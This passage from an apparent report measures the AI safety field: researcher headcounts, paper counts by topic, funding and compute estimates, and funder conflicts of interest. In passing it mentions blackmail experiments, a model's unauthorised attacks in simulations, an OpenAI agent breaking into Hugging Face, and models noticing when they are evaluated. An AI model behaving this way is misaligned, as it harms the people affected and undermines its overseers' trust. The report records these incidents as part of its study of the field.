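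University researchers are harder to count, because many of them don't call their work AI safety. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* suggests that 1,100 is too low because the list covers only organisations that use that label. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to enter the field, estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but gives no breakdown.

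Counts of paper authors make a number of that size plausible. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 9,634 authors as working purely on safety, but only 1,233 of those had written more than one paper in the collection. Many of the rest were presumably students or people who usually work on something else. Another 2,328 authors had written at least two papers and worked on both safety and ethics.

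Some of McAleese's entries are too high. He counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Someone who works there pointed out, in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, so fewer than 25 people work on catastrophic risk.

The most interesting objection to McAleese's estimates is that his figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016, but his new data put the number above 100. A reader suggested that he keeps discovering people who had already been working for years, and calculated that the current figure of 600 technical researchers might therefore be 50–100% too low, which would make the real number 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had also changed his method. He had previously assumed that each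 organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which lowered the figures for the early years. That explains part of the revision, but not why he found 604 technical staff in 2025 when his old model had predicted 484.

These numbers are very uncertain. An earlier estimate for 80,000 Hours, Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), combined three methods and also arrived at about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. For technical staff alone, the three methods gave 196, 267 and 580. One method used McAleese's data, so the two estimates of 400 are not independent. Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but his interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

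A reasonable estimate is that 1,100 people worked at organisations devoted to AI safety in 2025, though this may be a little low. The number of people whose main work bears on AI safety, wherever they are employed, is probably a few thousand.

### A partial count for 2026

There is no full count for 2026 yet, but Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates the number of safety staff at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked on safety full time. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

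McAleese had counted 105 people at the same companies, including governance staff. Hiring must explain some of the difference. But OpenAI's figure rose from 25 to about 200 within months, which suggests that Olson included kinds of work that McAleese left out. Her column doesn't define "safety", as Mentat complains. Using her figures for these companies would raise his total to nearly 1,400.

### How many people build AI

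*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI in March 2026. The figure covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. It is smaller than earlier estimates because it leaves out people who only use AI tools at work.

| People working on safety | People building AI | Ratio |
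|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical staff worldwide (600) | AI developers in the US (519,000) | 1 to 865 |
| McAleese's full count (1,100) | AI developers in the US (519,000) | 1 to 470 |
| "A few thousand", taken here as 3,000 | AI developers in the US (519,000) | 1 to 170 |
| Olson's count at four companies (373) | Everyone else at those companies (about 10,600) | 1 to 28 |

The first three ratios compare a worldwide figure with an American one, so a fully worldwide comparison would be even more lopsided. But most of the 519,000 people have presumably never worked on a frontier model, and someone who builds a fraud detector for a bank, for example, adds very little to catastrophic risk.

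The last ratio is the most relevant to frontier AI, but the 10,600 people it counts include lawyers and salespeople. If only half of them build models, the ratio is about 1 to 14. Developers far outnumber safety researchers on any of these definitions, but the ratio reaches one to several hundred only if "developers" includes many people who build ordinary software.

It is less clear whether the gap is widening. A reader of McAleese estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, and contrasted this with his figure of 21% for safety. That comparison is unfair to the safety field because the 21% excludes hiring by existing organisations. Headcounts also leave out the research that AI systems now do, which companies can direct mainly at capabilities or mainly at safety.

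### METR cannot find enough people

METR is one of the best-known independent evaluators, but its staff is small. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, puts it at 35 people and says that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, its founder, said that she would like a team many times larger and has been able to raise the funds, but that a shortage of talent was holding METR back. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said that the shortage already limits which questions METR can study, and that he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

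Money still plays some part. METR's president, Chris Painter, noted that the non-profit pays about as much as the AI companies but can't offer shares. At a company about to go public, shares may well be worth more than the salary. Painter thinks more AI company staff might move to METR if there were clear regulation.

Demand for such people may soon rise sharply. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require AI companies to have independent audits every year and an outside assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills that auditors need, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Members of Congress are preparing a bill that would let the government do some of the work until there are enough independent auditors.

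The White House Accord has a much earlier deadline. Its six signatories have each agreed to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. If each audit needed six people, the number METR has placed inside Anthropic, the six companies would need 36, one more than METR's entire staff. Accounting firms could supply some of them, but accountants can more easily check whether a company followed its procedures than whether a model is hiding something.

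### Two counts of papers

Papers look easier to count than people, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. The results differ almost as much, though.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the rise came after 2023, when there were 160. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords instead, and found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025 (about 12% of the total), up from about 600 (9%) in 2022.

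| | Silva | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Seven on machine learning and language, three on ethics | Machine learning and language only |
| What counts as safety | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Also toxicity, fairness, false information and other harms |
| Method | Language models judge each paper's main focus | Keyword search |
| Safety papers in 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | Over 2,000 (about 12%) |

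Definitions explain much more of the difference than the choice of conferences, which has very little effect. Only 27 of Silva's 1,282 safety papers came from the ethics conferences, and the share at the other seven was also 6.4%. But Silva put work on discrimination and privacy in a separate class, "AI ethics", which had 836 papers at those seven conferences in 2025. Adding them to the 1,255 safety papers gives 2,091, or just under 11%. That is close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's result, although the two sets won't contain exactly the same papers.

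The keyword search probably also picked up irrelevant papers, because the basic list includes "risk", which has an ordinary technical meaning in machine learning. Chalkidis and Søgaard used narrower terms where they could, but there were too many papers to check by hand. They say they care more about the trend than the exact numbers.

Researchers can mean very different things by "safety". Silva compared the new classification with that of Roytburg and Miller, who count general work on robustness and explanation as safety. Of the 1,882 papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's screening put only 27% in its safety class. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

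Silva's definition may also exaggerate the growth. It counts a paper about fooling an image classifier as reliability research, but a similar attack on a language model as safety research. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some of their work would have started to count as safety research even though its subject had changed little. Much of the growth is surely real, because relabelling alone could not explain a 38-fold rise.

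The labels are fairly reliable. A second language model's labels matched the first's on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as a candidate, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety was a real aim of the paper or a passing remark. Most candidates passed that last step, so much of the 85% agreement could be due to chance.

### What the papers study

Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's sample, and the topics closest to catastrophe have hardly any.

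| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting what a misaligned model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

In 2020, more than half of the papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 about 60% were about attacking, constraining or testing them.

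In Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader count, the main topics are false information and discrimination. Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, weapons and child abuse material, is a distant third. Chalkidis and Søgaard's own complaint was that researchers neglect harm to users' skills and mental health. They found ten papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025.

So only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of Silva's safety papers, had a main topic that is plainly about catastrophe. That figure understates the relevant work, most importantly because the sample leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of this work appears. Anthropic's blackmail experiments, METR's risk assessments and the UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 attack all came out as reports. Each paper also gets only one main topic, so a study of jailbreaks for biological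 weapons would probably count as red-teaming. And a paper on better alignment training could help reduce the risk of loss of control even if its abstract never mentions that risk.

The full total of 2,182 would be just as misleading, because it is too high. Under Silva's rules, a paper on a new way to visualise a small network's features counts as a safety paper, but it may never affect how anyone trains or monitors a frontier model. The number of relevant papers is somewhere between 28 and 2,182, and titles and abstracts can't narrow that range much.

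According to Silva, about 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements such as benchmark scores. Under 1% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit such a system. By the standards set out at the start, nearly all of this research provides proxy measures, and very little could supply outcome evidence.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why researchers choose the topics they do. Some harms are easy to test because they are easy to recognise in a model's output, and academics under pressure to publish prefer problems where they can expect progress. Companies favour work that keeps them within the law and makes customers trust the product. Universities then follow the companies, which have the computing power and hire away many of the best researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that these reasons come largely from their own impressions, but they fit the results.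 A student can attack an open-weight chatbot in a week, whereas a serious test of help with biological weapons needs specialists, security precautions and often a company's cooperation.

### When a safety test measures capability

Counting papers also assumes that safety papers improve safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) challenged this assumption. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and the paper proposed a way to detect this.

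They took dozens of language models and collected their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score:

*c* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here each *z* is the model's result on one test, rescaled so that different tests are comparable. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weights *w* that best capture the differences between models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by *c* and by their score on a safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always do better on the safety test, so a company could improve its "safety" score simply by training a larger model.

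Many well-known tests had this problem. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the correlation with capability was around 0.8, and it was similar on a test of moral judgement. But scores on some tests of social bias did not improve with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more about dangerous subjects.

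A test with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that gives false medical advice out of ignorance can hurt people, and a more knowledgeable model is safer in that respect. But this kind of safety will improve anyway as companies compete, so safety researchers deserve little credit for it.

The models in that study are now old, so the correlations may be different today. Models have become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which could have raised the correlations, but GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations show that a more capable model doesn't always do better.

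Later researchers have taken up the idea. Silva cites Ren and colleagues as a reason not to count general gains in reliability as safety. Roytburg and Miller mention the same criticism of using benchmarks and red-teaming as stand-ins for what people want from AI. Since 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, most could add a correlation check with little extra work.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

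A more serious worry is that some safety research makes AI more capable. The usual example is training models on human ratings, as Ouyang and colleagues did. People worried about AI safety did much of the early work on this method. It made models better behaved, but it also turned awkward text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, and the money that followed paid for larger models.

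Whether such a project was worthwhile depends on two effects. Suppose it brings a needed safety technique forward by *x* months and dangerous capabilities forward by *y* months. The time available to prepare then changes by

*x* − *y*

Society gains four months if *x* is 6 and *y* is 2, and loses four if *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. Both numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a rival would have found the same method three months later, neither can be much more than 3.

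Defenders of this research reply that companies adopt safety methods that are useful to them, and that a method protects people only if it is used. For example, the prototype of Anthropic's misuse filters refused too much ordinary traffic to go into a product, so most of the filter's usefulness for safety came from making it commercially acceptable.

That reply is convincing for filters, which don't make the underlying model more capable. It is less convincing for training methods that make a model more useful generally, since companies have strong reasons to develop those themselves. Work on keeping long-running agents within their instructions is hard to judge, because it could prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face but would also let companies sell agents for jobs that customers don't yet trust them with.

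Nobody has measured *x* or *y* for a real project, and estimates for human ratings would depend on guesses about what rival companies would have done. Researchers can at least report whether their method changes general capability. O'Brien and colleagues did this for filtered training data and found that general knowledge barely changed, so *y* for that project is probably close to zero.

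## Money and computing power

Nobody publishes a budget for AI safety as a whole, so an estimate has to combine separate figures from donors, companies, governments and investors. Many of these figures mix money already paid out with money only promised. For example, a pledge of $100 million over five years pays for no more work this year than a grant of $20 million.

### What donors gave

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Alexander Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, so only part of that went to AI safety.

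The best public figures for that part are old. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* draws on an overview on the forum LessWrong, which put Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $336 million up to 2024, or 12% of its giving. In 2023 the grants came to about $46 million. If the share was still 12% in 2025, Coefficient gave about $120 million to AI safety that year.

That is probably too low. In November 2025 Coefficient made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). But a large grant often has to last several years, and if this one lasts three, it adds only $12 million a year.

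Other donors are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave away about $34 million in its 2025 round, roughly $29 million of it for work on AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that FAR.AI, the non-profit that compared companies' safeguards, received in 2025 from this fund, Coefficient and others. Adding that $30 million to the donors' own totals would count the same money twice. Newer funds make double counting even easier. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Lightcone Commons, whose first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others.

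### A map of nearly $3 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and criticizes the AI safety movement, arrived at a much larger figure. In October 2026 she published a map of the movement's funding that totaled nearly $3 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient.

Her figures are politically influential. A year earlier, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that she put the donors' total at more than $1 billion at that time. The new total includes projected funds as well as past ones, so it does not show that the movement spent another $2 billion in the following year.

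Coefficient accounts for about $2.1 billion (71%) of the map's $3 billion. The LessWrong overview found $336 million from Coefficient up to 2024. The remaining $1.8 billion or so must be later grants, money that Coefficient has yet to give, or grants that the overview did not count as AI safety.

Such a total can't serve as a yearly budget. Suppose a foundation gave $100 million in each of the last four years and expects to give $600 million over the next three. A map of its funding would show $1 billion, although it has never spent more than $100 million in a year. The map is still useful for showing how much the movement depends on one donor, a dependence that would be worrying even if the total were half as large.

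The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has published a total twice as high. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that the group found a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion, and calls the New York Post's account of the finding deceptive. The group puts gifts to candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient has given away $7 billion in its history, mostly for other causes, so any total in the billions probably includes a lot of money for things like malaria nets.

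### Companies, governments and investors

Frontier developers don't publish what they spend on safety staff. The newspaper count of safety staff at four companies was 373 people. Assuming each costs $1 million a year, about twice METR's top salary to allow for shares and overheads, the total is about $370 million. The count dates from 2026, so the figure for 2025 would be lower.

Governments are more open. The British and American institutes have a combined budget of about $90 million a year. The budget of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit isn't public, but its 36 officials are unlikely to cost more than about $10 million. An institute that can't fill its posts will spend less than its budget.

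Investors have put money into firms that sell safety testing or research. In 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million for interpretability, and Irregular, a testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million. This money has been raised rather than just pledged, but a start-up may take years to spend it. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion the same year. Including that sum would more than double the broad estimate below, but the company is trying to build superintelligence, so most of its money is better counted as AI development.

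### How much computing power goes to safety

Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, which can cost more than the researchers. Only Anthropic is known to have published a recent figure for how much computing power it gives safety researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Research led by AI systems used about 12%.

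The 6% is a share of research computing, and Anthropic also uses a lot of computing power to serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety would get 3% of the total. The week may also have been unusual. For example, a large training run would lower safety's share even if the safety teams used as much computing power as usual.

Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that embedded outside evaluators will monitor numbers like these. That would help, particularly because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this same division during the autumn review.

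Checking the figure will require a definition of safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and that an auditor verify it. Under their strict rule, a project that makes models even slightly more capable counts as capability research, no matter how much it also helps safety. Much alignment training would then count as capability research, and Anthropic's 6% might shrink. They think that good auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but an error of six percentage points would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. If companies do raise that share, they can take the computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research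 and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

OpenAI pledged far more than 6% in July 2023, when it promised a new "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised amount. Estimates of current spending should therefore exclude the pledge.

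Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would have been a shrinking share of its growing computing power, because the 20% referred to what the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that share would fall to 2.5% by 2026 (20% ÷ 2³).

Estimating spending on safety computing takes some guesswork. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to its amended share filing, so its costs were about $17.6 billion. Suppose research computing accounted for $5 billion of that. A 6% share for safety would then be $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year, so the equivalent for 2025 would be about $300 million. If the other frontier developers together spent as much, the total for 2025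 would be about $600 million.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but they suggest that computing power inside companies may be the largest part of safety spending. It is also the part outsiders know least about.

### The ratio to AI development

The table combines these parts for 2025. The narrow definition covers donors and government institutes, whose work on safety is at least partly independent of the companies. The broad definition adds the companies' own safety work and safety start-ups, and uses higher guesses for how much donors gave.

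| Part | Narrow | Broad | Basis for the broad figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $120 million | $300 million | Assumes 30% of its giving, not 12% |
| Other donors | $30 million | $100 million | Adds a guess for smaller donors |
| Government institutes | $90 million | $100 million | Adds the EU's unit |
| Company safety staff | – | $370 million | 373 people at $1 million each |
| Company safety computing | – | $600 million | The estimate above |
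| Safety start-ups | – | $130 million | Money raised by two firms |
| **Total** | **$240 million** | **$1.6 billion** | |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index report*, an annual survey of the field, is the usual source for the other side of the comparison. Private investment in American AI companies was $285.9 billion in 2025, which gives:

- narrow: $285.9 billion ÷ $0.24 billion ≈ 1,200 to 1
- broad: $285.9 billion ÷ $1.6 billion ≈ 180 to 1

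The two figures in each ratio aren't directly comparable. The investment figure, like the count of American AI developers, includes many companies that add little to catastrophic risk and leaves out everything abroad. It also leaves out the enormous sums that Google, Meta and Microsoft spend from their own revenue.

Investment is also different from spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, because customers' payments cover most of its costs. The computing commitments reported in the news are future spending, whether the figure is the one in Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* or Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion. Dividing either sum by one year of safety grants would repeat the mistake of treating Weiss-Blatt's map as a budget.

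A comparison within one company avoids most of these problems. If safety work gets 6% of Anthropic's research computing, the ratio of other research to safety is about 16 to 1 (94 ÷ 6). This is much less lopsided than 1,200 to 1, and the staff ratios were also less lopsided within companies. But Anthropic presumably gives safety a larger share than most of its rivals do, and it decides which work counts as safety.

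Independent work looks tiny on any of these comparisons. Anthropic's costs averaged about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the amount in the narrow estimate for 2025 would have covered about 30 hours of them.

### The money that may be coming

Donors could soon have far more to give. Berger told Smith that AI wealth might add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. He relied on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expects the listings to create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion.

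The $40 billion is for all causes, not just AI safety. It would be about 6% of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The 10% is also optimistic. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will behave like earlier ones and pay out close to the minimum. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would cut the total to $18.5 billion. Some other charitable vehicles have no minimum.

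Of the two companies, only Anthropic has listed so far. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. OpenAI is now expected to list in 2027, as Parekh (2026) noted in October in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*.

| Source of money | Size | Amount set aside for AI safety |
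|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of its shares, or $75 billion at $1.5 trillion | None announced |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares | None announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, or $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion | No public total |
| Coefficient Giving | On track to give $2 billion in 2026 | No public total for 2026 |

Anthropic's fund may do little for safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep that research in-house and use the fund for other giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. The founders can give their shares to whatever they like, and their pledges are not legally binding.

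The OpenAI Foundation's stake is probably worth more than $130 billion, since investors have valued OpenAI well above $500 billion in 2026. But the foundation has paid out very little of it. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and "AI resilience" (preparing society for dangers from AI). In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes. Its best-documented round of grants, $40.5 million in late 2025, went to 208 community non-profits and was not for AI safety.

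Coefficient's $2 billion is also split among many causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that $1 billion of this year's money goes to global health charities, with another $3.5 billion to follow in 2027 and 2028. That leaves at most about $1 billion in 2026 for AI safety, farm animals, biosecurity and everything else.

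Even so, a small share of the new wealth would greatly increase the field's funding. If donors gave $37 billion a year and 1% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, more than the entire narrow estimate for 2025. At Coefficient's old share of 12%, it would receive $4.4 billion.

### Election spending

Some of the money has already gone into politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 American elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. One group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million with the backing of tech workers.

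That equals a fifth of the narrow estimate of all independent safety spending in 2025, which does not include it. The industry's main campaign group, Leading the Future, still had more than $31 million at the end of June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the group, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving so that candidates would not be too afraid of the industry's money to speak up. If that worked, some of the benefit would be that politicians felt freer to speak, which election results wouldn't show. A win by a candidate who took safety money would also be weak evidence that the money helped, because the candidate might have won anyway.

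### Can critics depend on AI wealth?

Most independent scrutiny of AI companies now relies on money from people who got rich from technology, and increasingly from AI itself. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this scrutiny is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. For instance, when its agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient, which is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects to receive some of their wealth.

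This can matter even without a corrupt bargain. A critic who persuaded governments to slow AI down could wipe out much of the wealth that pays for the criticism. Critics may also soften a report because they know the people involved. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. He describes the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

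*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the same case about SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects that include the ratings. The article concedes that SaferAI has downgraded companies, so the ratings aren't simply friendly, but objects that it has published no policy on conflicts of interest, which a drug-testing institute with similar ties would need. That objection seems right, and a policy would cost almost nothing.

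Defenders can point to what these critics have published. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, not by fees from the companies it assesses. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration two weeks before the company's listing, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, so the timing was hardly favourable to Anthropic. Still, published criticism can't show what other critics decided not to write, or which projects never got a grant.

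Berger replies that the alternatives are worse. He told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", that governments move slowly, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient has its own AI investments, but it has promised future shares from them to buy malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Giving away those profits leaves Coefficient with less reason to protect a share price.

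Berger is right that these groups need donors, but they don't all need donors with AI shares. Government grants, or money raised by a levy on developers and distributed by a public body, would weaken the link between the groups' funding and AI companies. Donors could also weaken it by selling their AI shares early and putting the proceeds into something unrelated to AI.

Selling early would also protect the field against a crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that the leading companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. A donor with three quarters of their wealth in AI shares would lose 60% of their wealth if those shares fell by 80% (0.75 × 0.8). Another comment was that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less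 valuable if AI had stalled. That depends on the cause of the crash. If shares fell because a model had done serious damage, independent investigators would have more work to do and donors would have less money to fund it.

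## The argument that the work is neglected

A donor with $1 million, or a graduate choosing a career, may want to know how much good they would do in AI safety compared with, say, malaria. That depends partly on the size of each problem and partly on how many capable people are already working on it. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, therefore compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

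### Three ratios

| Criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra person |

When someone multiplies the three, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once on top and once underneath, so they cancel. What remains is

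good done ÷ extra person

In a hypothetical example, solving a whole problem would save a million lives, so solving 1% of it would save 10,000. Increasing the resources for the problem by 1% would solve 0.1% of it, which would save 1,000 lives. One more person would increase the resources by 0.09%, and so would save about 90 lives (1,000 × 0.09). The same calculation works for an extra dollar.

People who use the framework usually assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of a field brings the same amount of progress. If *R* is the number of people and *s* the share of the problem they solve, then

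*s* = *k* ln *R* + constant

One more person adds *k* × ln((*R* + 1)/*R*), or approximately *k*/*R*. This shrinks as *R* grows, on the reasoning that people take the most promising projects first and leave worse ones for later recruits. With *k* set to match the invented example, each doubling of *R* solves about 7% of the problem.

| People in the field | Increase from one more person | Lives saved by that person in the example |
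|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25% | 250 |
| 1,100 | 0.09% | about 90 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 20 |

The first two rows match McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025. If those estimates are right and nothing else changed, the field's growth cut the value of adding one more person by almost two thirds in three years.

Neglectedness is also the ratio people know most about. Estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of perhaps five, but views on importance differ far more. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* mentions that in 2021 Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers how likely power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million. Someone who accepts the lowest estimate would have reason to ignore the problem even if nobody else were working on it.

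### Why companies and voters might spend too little

80,000 Hours thinks AI risk does well on all three criteria. It considers the stakes extreme and several approaches promising, and estimates that only a few thousand people work on it. The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. These comparisons are rough, since a conservation charity also employs people to look after land, but they suggest that the AI safety field is small for a problem that many experts consider one of the world's most serious.

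Companies are also likely to spend too little on safety for economic reasons. Safety is partly a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If one company publishes a way to detect deceptive models, its rivals and the public benefit too, so each company has a reason to let another do the work. A company may also lose money on a precaution that only it can take. Suppose the precaution costs $50 million and prevents $400 million of expected damage, a tenth of which would fall on the company. The company would lose $10 million by taking it, even though society as a whole would gain $350 million.

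Another reason is that a lasting loss of control would affect everyone born afterwards, and future people can't buy a safer product or vote for a stricter law today. 80,000 Hours also notes that elections give politicians little reason to look far ahead. How much this matters depends partly on how much people today owe to future generations. But the risk is important even considering only people alive now, because a 1% chance of everyone dying would mean about 80 million expected deaths.

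Finally, a company that slows down can lose ground to its rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They know this pressure first-hand, but they also have a motive to blame competition because their employers are still racing. Even a company with good intentions may race because it thinks its rivals are more reckless.

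These reasons make it likely that companies and governments spend too little on safety, but they don't show how large the shortfall is or how much of it donors have already covered.

### What AI researchers want

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports the results of the 2024 round in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In that round, which had 1,580 respondents, 72% wanted safety research to get more priority, and over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The share wanting more priority was similar in the 2023 round, at 70%, with 2,778 respondents.

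The people who answered may be unusually worried. A reader commenting on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* pointed out that only 15% of those invited had responded that year, and suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open the survey. This bias could matter, but it would have to be large to overturn the result. Support among everyone invited would be below half only if it were under about 46% among those who didn't respond, compared with 70% among those who did. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

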